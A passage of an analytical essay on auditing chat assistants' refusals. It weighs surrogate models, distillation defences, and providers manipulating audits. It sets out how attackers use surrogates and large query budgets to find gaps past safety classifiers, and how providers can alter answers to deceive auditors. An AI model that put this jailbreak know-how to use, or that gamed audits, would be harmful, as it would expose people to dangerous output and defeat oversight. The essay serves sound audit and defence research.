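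The surrogates in Angell and colleagues' experiments learned nothing from the target's refusals. They became more like the target in general, and attacks transferred better as a result. This weakens the connection between the attacker's gain and the refusal boundary. If attackers can get most of what they need this way, a provider couldn't stop them by making its refusals harder to predict, and an auditor who copies those refusals may be giving attackers little that is new.

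Auditors seem to need a different kind of surrogate than attackers do. In *Audit Me If You Can*, three surrogates of different designs reached similar levels of error, and a small one did so fastest, after about 200 queries. The researchers concluded that an auditor's surrogate has to match the target's outputs but not its internal representations. They tested an abusive-language detector, with only three runs per design, so the result is weak evidence about chat assistants. Still, a small model that predicts refusals well enough for an audit could be a poor one for preparing an attack.

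Angell and colleagues trained surrogates this way for open target models with at most 27 billion parameters and no separate classifier in front of them. Making a surrogate more like the model behind a service may not help against a classifier that the provider has trained separately, which is why the researchers recommend such classifiers. They also warn that lenient grading exaggerates transfer by counting harmless answers as successes. A surrogate that predicts only refusals would also count those answers as successes.

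In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) attacked the open model Llama 2 through a surrogate and succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 22% when they attacked the model directly. However, they needed the model's weights to build the surrogate. The result is sometimes relevant to developers who test their own models. It provides little evidence about the second premise, because someone who already has the weights can run the model privately, with no provider to count flagged queries, and doesn't have to learn anything from its answers.

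Mu and colleagues came closest to testing the premise directly. They report that direct attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded 84% of the time with 27.4 detected queries per harmful request, while attacks through a surrogate trained on the model's answers succeeded 80–92% of the time with 1.5 to 3.1. The success rates are about equal, so the benefit was almost entirely a 9- to 18-fold drop in detected queries, as the cost model predicts.

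This result has several limitations. A stand-in classifier detected the queries, and OpenAI's own monitoring might have caught more or fewer of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo was an old model in 2024, and training the surrogate brought almost no gain on the newer GPT-4o mini with a harder set of requests. As the study's title indicates, the surrogate learned from harmless data, so this too is evidence about imitating a model in general, not about copying its refusal boundary.

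### Getting through without a surrogate

Attackers can also succeed without a surrogate. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, got past both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 without one. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported in February 2026 that this took about $330 and 660,000 queries for Anthropic's classifiers and about $210 and 800,000 queries for OpenAI's. UK AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans.

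If only money mattered, this would nearly refute the second premise. A few hundred dollars is not much more than Yao and colleagues paid to copy a commercial assistant, so an attacker who can get through directly for that price has little reason to build a copy first. The price leaves out months of research and development, but an attacker using a surrogate would have to develop a method too.

But the exemption from bans makes a large difference. UK AISI says that standard accounts would probably have been banned for repeated flags. It doesn't say how many queries were flagged, but if half of the 660,000 were, and the provider closed each account after seven flags, the attack would have used up about 47,000 accounts. Even at a dollar each, the accounts would have cost more than 140 times as much as the queries.

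In that situation, training a surrogate with 1,800 flagged queries would be worthwhile even if it eliminated just 1% of the 330,000. But the surrogate would need to be accurate very close to the classifier's boundary, where surrogates have done worst, and the search would tend to find the places where it was wrong. Nobody has reported trying this against the same classifiers.

The second premise is therefore much more plausible for providers that act on flagged queries than for those that don't. If a provider closes accounts quickly, searching on a surrogate, where the provider can't see the queries, could help an attacker a lot, especially one who needs many gaps or can use a surrogate someone else built. The experiments on language models support this only for surrogates that imitate the target's general behavior or are derived from its weights.

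Researchers would have to compare three attackers to find out what a copy of the refusal boundary itself adds, giving each the same allowance of flagged queries on a current commercial system. One would search directly, another would practise on an ordinary open model, and the third would practise on the same open model after training it on the system's refusals. None of these studies made that comparison. Suya and colleagues came closest with image classifiers, where the ordinary models provided most of the benefit.

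## How provider monitoring and altered answers affect each side

Auditors and attackers both have to get their answers from the provider. The provider wants to stop attackers, but it also wants to keep its paying customers, prevent competitors from copying its model and do well in audits. A measure that serves one of these aims can hinder an auditor, whether or not the provider intends it to.

In 2026 much of this effort went into stopping distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies mainly sought Claude's reasoning, coding and tool use rather than its refusals, but the defences can affect anyone who sends many queries.

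### Detecting query patterns

Anthropic looks for large volumes of queries on a narrow subject, repetitive prompts, and signs that accounts are working together, such as shared payment methods and synchronised timing. The number of queries per account wouldn't be enough to tell attackers from auditors. By Anthropic's figures, the fraudulent accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, fewer than the 865 questions an auditor needs to estimate the medical assistant's refusal rate.

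Careful audits are often repetitive, like the requests of an attacker who tries many wordings of one prompt. Liu and colleagues sent political requests that differed only in the place they named, and Weidener and colleagues sent each protein-design request five times. Auditors could vary their prompts more, but then they couldn't be sure what caused a difference in refusals. An audit of the overall refusal rate is easier to disguise than a comparison between groups because it can use random questions from patients, which look more like ordinary traffic.

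Sending questions quickly can also expose an auditor. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, tells providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can. An auditor who opened an account and sent 865 questions that afternoon might well fit that description. Slowing to 50 questions a day would extend the audit to 18 days.

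Detection seems to have become much more effective. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. If someone sent 3,600 queries to train a refusal surrogate, the same loss would leave them with 36 to 360 responses. With 360, they could still learn that the medical assistant usually refuses questions about drug doses, which took about 200. But they would have far fewer than the 90,000 answers that Zhang and colleagues used to train a surrogate to rank wordings.

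Some defences, such as hiding a model's reasoning, hardly affect refusal surrogates. A provider can't hide a refusal in the same way, because users need to know whether they got help. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, emphasises protecting the model's exact reasoning. O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that, in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. O’Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an automated task is going wrong. Auditors also lose a possible clue to why the system refused.

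### Closing accounts

OpenAI closes thousands to tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week, sometimes a whole network at a time, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's report on the November statement. These closures make an attack more expensive but don't necessarily stop it. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and new accounts replaced those Anthropic banned.

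Account closures can also come too late to prevent a copy. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September 2026, traces one campaign back to the first week of July, while someone could send the few thousand queries for a coarse refusal surrogate in an afternoon.

A university or a regulator can't buy thousands of fake accounts, so losing a few may end its audit. Fraudsters often gained access through educational accounts and security research programmes, so Anthropic has tightened its checks on both. Those checks also affect honest auditors, who would use the same routes.

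An audit of false refusals is especially likely to lose accounts if the provider counts every refused request as a flagged query. The auditor's 865 harmless questions would produce about 87 refusals. If the provider closed an account after seven, as in the earlier example, the audit would use up 12 accounts, even though the policy allows every question. Patients could lose accounts too, because the assistant refuses two thirds of drug-dose questions. Someone who asked only about doses would lose their account after 10 or 11 questions on average. The provider can avoid most of these closures by counting only refusals on dangerous subjects, which would still catch most attackers.

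### Changing the boundary often

A provider can make surrogates outdated by changing what it refuses. In the earlier break-even example, with one gap per 1,000 candidates, training a surrogate took more work than it saved until the attacker's second success. If the boundary changes before then, the attacker has wasted much of that work. But an attacker who has already found a gap needs only one query to check whether it still works, and someone searching without a surrogate has no training to repeat.

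The closest evidence on how fast copiers adapt comes from MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This shows how quickly a well-organised copier can start collecting new data, but not how much a refusal surrogate would lose from each change.

An auditor can repeat a simple count cheaply. A monthly 865-query audit would take 10,380 queries a year, or about $208 at two cents each. The bigger problem is that the system soon changes and each result goes out of date, as happened to Okonkwo and colleagues' audit of Fable 5. A provider that constantly changed its boundary could dismiss almost any finding as outdated.

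Frequent changes also make the assistant less predictable for patients and for developers who build on it. Each change may add false refusals, as López-Ávila and colleagues' retraining did.

### Randomising answers

Suppose the provider reverses 10% of its decisions at random, so that some requests it would have answered get a refusal and some it would have refused get an answer. The medical assistant's refusal rate on harmless questions rises from 10% to

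0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 18%.

An auditor who knows how often the provider reverses its decisions can recover the original rate by subtracting 0.10 from the observed rate and dividing by 0.80. This division also magnifies the sampling error, so the number of queries needed for a margin of two percentage points is

n = 1.96² × 0.18 × 0.82 / (0.02² × 0.80²) ≈ 2,200.

That is about 2.6 times the original 865.

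An attacker mapping the boundary can send each candidate three times and take the majority verdict. This verdict is wrong if at least two of the three answers are reversed, which happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. The increase in queries is therefore similar for both sides, since the auditor sends 2.6 times as many and the attacker three times as many.

This comparison doesn't hold for every attacker. Someone trying to locate the boundary precisely would need more queries. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiments, random alterations multiplied the queries needed to extract a linear classifier by about 40. An attacker who only wants a harmful answer would benefit, because the provider would now give some out at random. In the earlier case of 10,000 harmful requests with 50 gaps, reversing 10% of decisions closes about five of the gaps but answers about 995 requests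 that the assistant would have refused. An attacker then gets an answer about once every ten submissions, compared with once every 200 before.

No sensible provider would reverse decisions in both directions for dangerous requests. It could instead refuse 10% of the requests it would have answered, without answering any it would have refused. The table assumes that the auditor knows which scheme the provider uses.

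| Random change | Harmless questions refused | Harmful requests answered, of 10,000 | Auditor's queries | Attacker's submissions per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50 | 865 | 200 |
| 10% reversed in both directions | 18% | about 1,040 | about 2,200 | about 10 |
| 10% of answers become refusals | 19% | about 45 | about 1,825 | about 222 |

The one-way version is safer, but it more than doubles the auditor's work while adding only 11% to the attacker's. The attacker needs only one answer and can ignore the extra refusals, but the auditor has to correct for them. Patients are hurt most, because the assistant now refuses almost twice as many of their questions.

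If the provider keeps its scheme secret, an auditor can look for it by repeating questions. With independent two-way reversals, two answers to the same question would disagree 18% of the time, even if the assistant were otherwise consistent. The provider could prevent these disagreements by always reversing the same questions, but those reversals would then be a lasting part of the boundary, and an auditor should count them as ordinary false refusals and gaps.

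### Altering answers for suspected copiers

A provider can also alter answers only for the accounts it suspects. The three US agencies recommend that providers "subtly alter responses" to make suspected distillation less rewarding. Hsiao (2026) points out in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* that the provider would do this without telling the user.

Altering answers could be a good defence against attackers, who need correct instructions and may not have the expertise to notice an error. An auditor counting refusals needs to know only whether the assistant answered, so the count would still be accurate if the provider changed only the quality of answers. It would be wrong if the provider also changed which requests it refused. Any audit of answer quality would be wrong in either case.

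Honest customers could also get altered answers by mistake. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of which belong to copiers. If its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly suspects one in 200 of the others, the provider will alter answers for 21,600 copiers' accounts and almost 50,000 honest ones. Anthropic's February report doesn't give an error rate for its detection. Unlike customers whose accounts are closed, those who get quietly weakened answers may not know to complain. Anthropic made its hidden restriction on Fable 5 visible after criticism, but following the agencies' advice would bring back hidden restrictions for suspected copiers.

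### Changing the model after an audit

A provider that recognises an auditor can deliberately deceive them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public advertisement library, which Japanese regulators were searching for scams. Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, repeatedly ran the same searches itself and deleted the scam advertisements it found. This made scam advertisements in Japan look rarer than they were, and Meta avoided the expense of checking advertisers systematically.

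In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) studied a company that answers an audit honestly and then switches to a different model. The new model must give the same answers to the audited questions, in case the auditor asks them again, but the company can change anything else. The auditor measures disparity, the difference in how often two groups get a certain outcome, such as a refusal. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof to within ε if every model the company could switch to has a disparity within ε of the auditor's estimate.

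An accurate audit can fail this test badly. Suppose the medical assistant never refuses native speakers, and there are 800 possible questions from people writing in a second language. The auditor sends a random 400 of these and the assistant refuses 40, so the auditor correctly estimates a disparity of about 10 percentage points. The company could then make the assistant refuse all 400 questions that the auditor didn't send. This would raise the disparity to 55 points (440 refusals out of 800) without changing any of the audited answers.

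An auditor who knows what kind of model the company uses may be able to rule out such a switch. If the model is a linear classifier, for example, a well-chosen set of answers largely determines the rest. Yan and Zhang's practical method trains surrogates to help choose the questions. If this approach worked on chat assistants, it would have a real advantage over random sampling, which would be a reason to doubt the third premise.

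It probably doesn't. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that if a model can fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing questions gives better protection than random sampling. An answer to one question then places no limit on the answers to others. A disparity can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2, and the range still open to the company after the audit is

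2 − (share of the first group's questions audited + share of the second group's questions audited).

Auditing 10% of each group's questions leaves a range of 1.8. Auditing 865 of 100,000 questions, split in proportion to group size, leaves a range of 1.98, so the audit guarantees almost nothing about the company's later behaviour.

Godinot and colleagues also tested 500 combinations of settings for four types of model, from linear classifiers to boosted decision trees, on three tabular datasets. The better a model could fit arbitrary labels, the more freedom a company had to manipulate an audit's result. They didn't test language models, but these can memorise a great deal, and a provider can also use a filter to override particular answers without changing the model. The proof covers the worst a company could do and isn't evidence that most companies would do it.

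More queries do reduce the company's freedom. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much a company with no technical limits can always increase a disparity after an audit of B questions:

(N − B) / s,

or zero if B exceeds N. Here N is the number of answers the company would want to change, and s is the size of the larger group. Suppose there are 1,000 questions from each of two groups and the assistant refuses 10% of both. To favour the first group as much as possible, the company would answer the 100 questions it had refused from that group and refuse the 900 it had answered from the other, so N is 1,000. Even if the auditor chose the best 400 questions to send, the company could still create a disparity of 60 percentage points. The auditor would have to send 1,000 of the 2,000 questions to rule this out. In tests with logistic regression and neural networks,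 the manipulation that Verma and colleagues found was smaller than the formula gives, because those models couldn't produce every pattern of answers.

### Changing answers during an audit

A provider that knows which queries come from the auditor can give the auditor false answers and treat everyone else as before, without changing its model. Godinot and colleagues (2026) calculate the minimum number of answers the provider has to change.

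In an audit of 400 questions, with 200 from each group, one changed answer moves a group's refusal rate by half a percentage point, so hiding one point of disparity takes two changes. For example, if the assistant refuses 24 of 200 questions from second-language speakers and 20 of 200 from native speakers, the disparity is two points. The provider can reduce it to one by answering two of the 24. In general, the number of changes is at least the disparity to be hidden multiplied by the size of the smaller group. With only 40 second-language questions in the audit, a single change would hide up to 2.5 points.

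The auditor can try to catch this by including check queries, questions for which they already know the system's normal answer. If the provider changes m of n answers, and the auditor includes k check queries, the chance of catching at least one change is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k,

where q is the probability that the provider can't tell a check query from the rest. With two changes among 400 answers and 50 check queries that the provider can't recognise, q is 1 and the chance is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. If the provider recognises half of the check queries, it falls to about 12%.

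However, a one-point disparity in an audit of this size would be weak evidence of a real difference even if nobody had altered the answers, because the margin of error is about six points either way when refusal rates are around 10%. Hiding a ten-point disparity would require altering 20 answers, and the same 50 check queries would catch at least one of them 92% of the time.

The formula also assumes that any mismatch proves manipulation, which isn't true of a chat assistant whose answers vary. If an honest assistant gives an unusual answer 2% of the time, 50 check queries will produce at least one mismatch about 64% of the time. The auditor would have to compare the mismatch rate with the normal rate, which makes small manipulations even harder to catch.

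### Hiding which queries count

Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that keeps the provider from knowing which answers the auditor will use. The provider and the auditor first agree on a large set of candidate questions, and the provider records its answers to all of them. The provider then gives the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the recorded answers, so it can't change them later. The auditor picks a random sample and retrieves only those answers.

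The auditor retrieves an answer using private information retrieval. In simplified form, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a one in the position of the wanted answer and zeros everywhere else. The provider combines this list with its table, without being able to read the list, and returns an encrypted result that the auditor decrypts to get the answer. Retrieval from a small table of 128 kibibytes takes about a millisecond.

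The provider now has to alter answers throughout the candidate set to be confident of changing the auditor's result. With 2,000 candidates split equally between two groups, hiding one percentage point of disparity takes ten changes, compared with two for 400 candidates. The share altered is the same, so each check query is no more likely to expose the provider. The protocol helps because the provider doesn't know which sample the auditor will draw. If the provider lowers the disparity only to the permitted limit, the sample will still exceed that limit about half the time, so the provider has to alter more answers.

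Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for classifiers that predict loan defaults, reoffending and hate speech, assuming the provider wants to hide half of its disparity. With 50 check queries, the chance of catching the provider rose from 20% to 36% for loan defaults by gender and from 68% to 90% for reoffending by race. For hate speech by language, where the smallest group made up 8% of the candidates, it rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

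These gains depend on how cautious the provider is. In every case, the provider under the protocol is assumed to change about as many answers as it would take to remove all of the disparity, while the provider in the ordinary audit removes only half. That accounts for the near-doubling at low detection rates. A provider willing to risk failing the audit could change fewer answers and would be harder to catch. The provider also knows the whole candidate set, so it can still treat those questions better than everyone else's. The auditor therefore still needs check queries with answers from another source, and Godinot and colleagues suggest human labellers or the provider's own public interface.

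### Comparing with ordinary accounts

A surrogate could be one such source. The auditor would train it on answers collected through ordinary accounts, then compare its predictions with the answers the provider gives when it recognises the auditor. Godinot and colleagues don't test this, but the medical assistant gives a rough idea of how well it might work.

Suppose the provider recognises the auditor and answers half of the questions it would normally refuse, so that an audit of 1,000 questions finds 50 refusals instead of 100. The auditor's surrogate predicts that the provider will refuse all 120 drug-dose questions in the audit. The auditor then sends another 1,000 questions through ordinary accounts and finds that the surrogate predicts about 20 refusals too many. Subtracting those gives a corrected prediction of 100 refusals, give or take 21, so the 50 in the official audit would be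 very unlikely to occur by chance.

The auditor could have reached the same conclusion without the surrogate by counting the refusals among the 1,000 ordinary answers, which would also predict 100, give or take 26. Sending the official audit's questions through ordinary accounts would be better, because it would show which answers had changed. The surrogate is also too inaccurate to catch small manipulations. In an audit of 400 questions, it would disagree with about 24 honest answers, with a standard deviation of about five, so two false answers would make no noticeable difference.

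A surrogate has an advantage when the auditor needs to keep the audit questions secret. If the auditor sends them through ordinary accounts before the audit, the provider may notice and prepare for them, as Meta did with the regulators' searches. A surrogate trained on other questions avoids this risk, provided the audit questions aren't too different from its training data. Verma and colleagues cite earlier research showing that, under certain conditions, an auditor's prior knowledge can limit manipulation if it is private, but not if it is public. A surrogate that the auditor keeps private might supply such knowledge. This counts modestly against the third premise.

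A mismatch doesn't by itself prove that the provider lied. OpenAI sets different boundaries for different accounts, and an assistant can behave differently on a website than through a developer interface. The auditor would have to collect both sets of answers at the same time and under the same settings before attributing the difference to the audit.

The comparison also works only if the provider doesn't link the ordinary accounts to the auditor, so auditors, like attackers, have to avoid being recognised. Better detection of coordinated accounts makes attacks harder, but it also makes it easier for a dishonest provider to recognise auditors and give them the answers they want to see. Auditors have much less suspicious activity to hide. Fifty volunteers could each send 20 harmless questions and get about two refusals, while the attacker without a surrogate in the earlier example made 999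 flagged queries for each success. However, auditors without legal protection may have to break the provider's terms of use, which attackers don't mind doing.

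## Audits that do not copy the boundary

The best reasons so far to doubt the third premise are that a surrogate can predict what a withdrawn model would have refused, and that an auditor can keep a surrogate secret from the provider. Both are weaker if auditors can learn as much in other ways, such as by asking narrower questions from outside the system or getting permission to look inside it.

### Three ways to measure unequal treatment

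*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) compares three ways to find out whether a model treats groups differently. For example, if the medical assistant refuses 20% of questions from people writing in a second language and 10% from native speakers, the disparity is 10 percentage points.

The auditor could estimate the difference in refusal rates between two groups by counting refusals in a random sample of requests from each. The sample size needed doesn't depend on how complicated the boundary is. The auditor could instead train a surrogate on the assistant's answers and calculate the difference from its predictions, but this takes about as many queries as learning the boundary for any other purpose. The surrogate may also be more accurate for one group than the other, because it is trained without information about who is asking.

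Ajarra and Basu propose asking only about the difference. The auditor submits a question x₁ from a second-language speaker together with a question x₂ from a native speaker, and receives

h(x₁) − h(x₂),

where h is 1 if the assistant refuses and 0 if it answers. With random pairs, the example works out like this:

| Second-language speaker's question | Native speaker's question | Auditor receives | Share of pairs |
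|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | Answered | +1 | 18% |
| Answered | Refused | −1 | 8% |
| Refused | Refused | 0 | 2% |
| Answered | Answered | 0 | 72% |

The average over the whole set of questions is 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10, which is the disparity. This average is the same however the auditor pairs the questions.

Random pairs don't save any queries. A thousand pairs give a margin of error of about three percentage points, the same as counting refusals among the same 2,000 questions. Ajarra and Basu save queries by skipping pairs whose result they can already work out. Their algorithm starts with a set of candidate patterns of differences between the groups. It draws pairs at random, queries a pair only if the remaining candidates predict different results for it, and then discards the candidates that were wrong. It calculates the disparity from one of the remaining candidates, which is a kind of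 surrogate that predicts differences between groups instead of refusals.

The saving depends on how much auditors can learn about other pairs from each result. Ajarra and Basu prove that comparisons can be far more informative than ordinary queries for linear classifiers with two features. But the proof requires pairing each example in one group with a copy rotated by 90 degrees in the other. They point out that the advantage disappears if any two examples can form a pair.

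### What comparisons give away

A result of +1 or −1 reveals both decisions, but 0 means the assistant either refused both questions or answered both. In the example, 1,000 comparisons would reveal 520 of the 2,000 decisions outright. Most of the rest are easy to guess because the assistant answers most questions. Someone who assumed that every 0 meant two answers would get 40 decisions wrong, so they would have 98% of all 2,000 right.

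Rare gaps would be even more exposed. If the pairs were harmful requests and 0.5% of each group's requests were gaps, a gap's partner would be a refused request 99.5% of the time, and the result would identify the gap. Comparison queries would therefore do little to stop an attacker who could send them. Ajarra and Basu suggest that the model's owner could choose a pool of questions that reveals little. A pool of harmless questions would keep gaps out of the results, but a dishonest owner could fill the pool with questions on which the model treats both groups alike.

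Comparisons also reveal more if the auditor chooses the pairs. Suppose the assistant always tells native speakers how many bones an adult has. When the auditor pairs that question with one from a second-language speaker, the result is 1 if the assistant refuses the second-language speaker and 0 if it answers, which is what an ordinary query would have shown. To prevent this, someone other than the auditor would have to draw the pairs.

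### What the hardness result covers

Ajarra and Basu also argue that recovering a model from comparisons is computationally intractable. In their problem, someone has a list of candidate models, one of which is the target, and a list of possible comparisons, and must decide whether some set of at most B comparisons would identify the target, whichever candidate it is. They prove that this problem is NP-complete by showing that it is at least as hard as the test cover problem, in which a doctor looks for the fewest tests that would distinguish every pair of diseases on a list.

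No known method efficiently finds the smallest set of comparisons in every case, but that doesn't mean a typical model is hard to copy. An attacker can use a larger set. Repeatedly picking the comparison that separates the most remaining pairs of candidates gives a set that is larger than the smallest by at most a logarithmic factor. A rough copy of the model may also be enough to find a gap.

The proof doesn't show that comparisons protect a model better than ordinary answers. In every comparison it uses, all the candidate models make the same decision on one of the two items, so the result reveals only the decision on the other. The same argument therefore shows that choosing the fewest ordinary queries that identify a model is also NP-complete. Yet Tramèr and colleagues used ordinary labels to copy several kinds of model with more than 99% agreement.

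### Experiments on tabular data

Ajarra and Basu tested their comparison method on three datasets, covering reoffending, credit and student performance. After 1,000 queries, it generally estimated disparities much more accurately than either reconstruction or direct counting, but reconstruction had essentially no error when it identified the exact model from a finite list of candidates. On the reoffending data, the comparison method was off by 0.002 percentage points and Yan and Zhang's earlier method by 0.005, both too small to matter in an audit. On the student data, the comparison method was off by about 0.7 points.

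To measure protection against extraction, they calculated how far the audit narrowed down the list of candidate models. If 1,000 candidates fit at the start and 20 fit at the end, the audit leaked log₂(1,000/20), or about 5.6 bits, out of the roughly 10 bits needed to identify the model. They report substantially lower leakage for comparisons than for reconstruction at every query budget they tested. This result bears most directly on whether auditors can avoid helping attackers, but it would probably be weaker for refusals. When one outcome is much more common than the other, as in the medical example, a result of 0 hides very little.

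In a version of the method that repeats its comparisons, the error rose only from 1.9 to 2.1 points when the model's owner falsified 40% of the results.

### What would have to change for free text

The datasets list each person's group and record every decision as yes or no. A chat assistant's provider often doesn't know which group a user belongs to, so the auditor would have to write or collect questions that make the group clear. Someone would also have to decide which responses count as refusals before calculating the difference. The provider could count evasive answers in its own favour, but if the auditor decided instead, it would see both responses, so the comparison would hide nothing.

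The algorithm would also have to tolerate randomness in the assistant's responses. It permanently discards a candidate after one wrong prediction, so a single unusual response could eliminate the best candidate. More seriously, it needs a set of candidate patterns, which is hard to draw up without knowing the rough shape of the boundary. If the set included every possible pattern, the result for one pair could not be used to predict any other, so the algorithm could not save queries by skipping pairs.

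Even with these problems solved, comparisons would show an auditor only whether an assistant refuses one group more than the other, not how often it refuses overall. With random pairs, an assistant that refused 90% of both groups' questions would produce the same mix of results as one that refused 10%: +1 for 9% of pairs, −1 for another 9% and 0 for the rest. Restricting the auditor to comparisons would also do little to protect a public assistant, because anyone with an ordinary account can see each refusal. The restriction makes more sense for systems the public can't query, such as an unreleased model.

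Direct counting is therefore still the best of the three routes for measuring group differences on a public assistant, and it needs no surrogate. This supports the third premise.

### Looking inside the system

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that serious audits require more than querying the model, and describes several other kinds of access. Grey-box access reveals some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect everything in the model and retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers related information, such as code, training data and internal test results.

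One of their objections to black-box audits is that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so they miss rare failures. Another is that auditors can't study a system's parts separately, including its input and output filters. This second limit makes refusals harder to audit. Okonkwo and colleagues had to infer from the pattern of Fable 5's refusals whether its safeguards were broader than Anthropic had described. Seeing the filter's specification might have settled the question.

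Deeper access would also let auditors make some measurements with far fewer queries, an advantage that a surrogate trained on black-box answers does not offer. With output probabilities, an auditor could calculate a model's own chance of refusing a request instead of estimating it from repeated queries. Access to records would help with rare events. When Anthropic's classifiers flagged 0.05% of exchanges, an outsider would have needed about 200,000 typical exchanges to see 100 flags, but the company already had the flags on file.

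Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. A system's answers are direct evidence of what it does, whereas its code or training data may leave its behaviour open to argument. The same black-box test also works on different systems and after retraining, and needs few enough resources to repeat often. They accept that black-box access can't reveal developers' intentions or whether they follow good practice, and that auditors sometimes need more. Their disagreement with Casper and colleagues is mostly about how much more, since they think access to the entire development process is often unnecessary.

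Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical test with a legal presumption. Suppose a provider promises to refuse at most 5% of harmless questions, and an auditor sends 865. If the law presumes that the provider has kept its promise, the auditor needs about 55 refusals to prove otherwise at the usual 5% significance level. If the provider has to prove that it kept the promise, it can refuse no more than about 32. Between those two counts, the presumption decides the case unless someone collects more evidence, such as through more queries or deeper access. A surrogate's predictions wouldn't count as new observations.

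### What each level of disclosure reveals

*Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of manipulation auditors can detect with different amounts of information. In hard manipulation, a company edits a finished model to change a particular decision. In soft manipulation, it trains many reasonable models and keeps the one whose decisions suit the company best. The paper assumes that companies avoid outright lies but may be vague about what they did.

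| What the auditor receives | Hard manipulation | Soft manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Undetected | Undetected |
| Also the ability to send queries | Undetected | Undetected |
| Also training data and code | Detected | Undetected |
| Also a plan registered before training | Detected | Detected |

Both hard and soft manipulation were tested on four datasets about credit, income and reoffending. Hard manipulation could reverse any chosen person's decision, with one exception, while keeping the model's error score within 1% of the original. The soft manipulation tests trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models per dataset. Under the same 1% limit, they found a model that reversed the decision for 4.6% to 48.5% of people, depending on the dataset. Requiring the models to pass several performance checks reduced this range to 3.4% to 35.0%.

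A chat provider could do something similar by training several versions of an assistant and releasing the one that refuses the fewest questions on a test auditors are known to use. A surrogate wouldn't expose this, because it learns only from the released version's answers, which are consistent with one another. An auditor could check whether the good score holds on fresh questions, but would need inside information to prove how the provider chose that version.

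Chou and colleagues also reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings. Every field they covered required some documentation, but none required companies to register a plan in advance.

Registration is impractical for products that change constantly, so for those they recommend that companies keep dated versions of their models. This would largely remove the strongest argument for surrogates. If patients complained that last year's medical assistant wouldn't discuss a certain drug, an auditor could query last year's version. A surrogate would still be useful if the provider had deleted the old version or wouldn't let anyone query it.

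### Who gets deeper access

In late 2026, deeper access mostly goes to a few organisations that have agreements with providers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the nonprofit METR would get "employee-like access" and publish its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

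These projects show that providers can let vetted outsiders examine unreleased models and training data on site without giving that material to attackers. That counts against the fourth premise. But none of the four projects is meant to measure how often an assistant refuses harmless questions. The evaluators at OpenAI, for example, are studying problems such as whether models deceive people or undermine their developers' controls.

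Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch dangers that arise while the company trains the model or uses it internally. This argument doesn't apply well to false refusals, because patients encounter them in the released product, where outsiders can measure them.

Governments have some access that ordinary auditors lack. UK AISI tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards through accounts exempt from bans. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare described in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order doesn't give independent auditors the same access.

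EU law requires more, at least on paper. According to Cen and Alur, the Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines, and provides for special researcher access to data and systems. The AI Act requires assessments of high-risk AI systems, though providers can carry out some of these themselves. An amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A general chat assistant would not automatically count as high-risk.

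### Researchers without an agreement

Everyone else has to work under the provider's terms of service, which commonly forbid reverse engineering. A provider might take that to include training a surrogate on its system's answers. Counting refusals is much harder to describe as reverse engineering, so an auditor has both legal and practical reasons not to use a surrogate.

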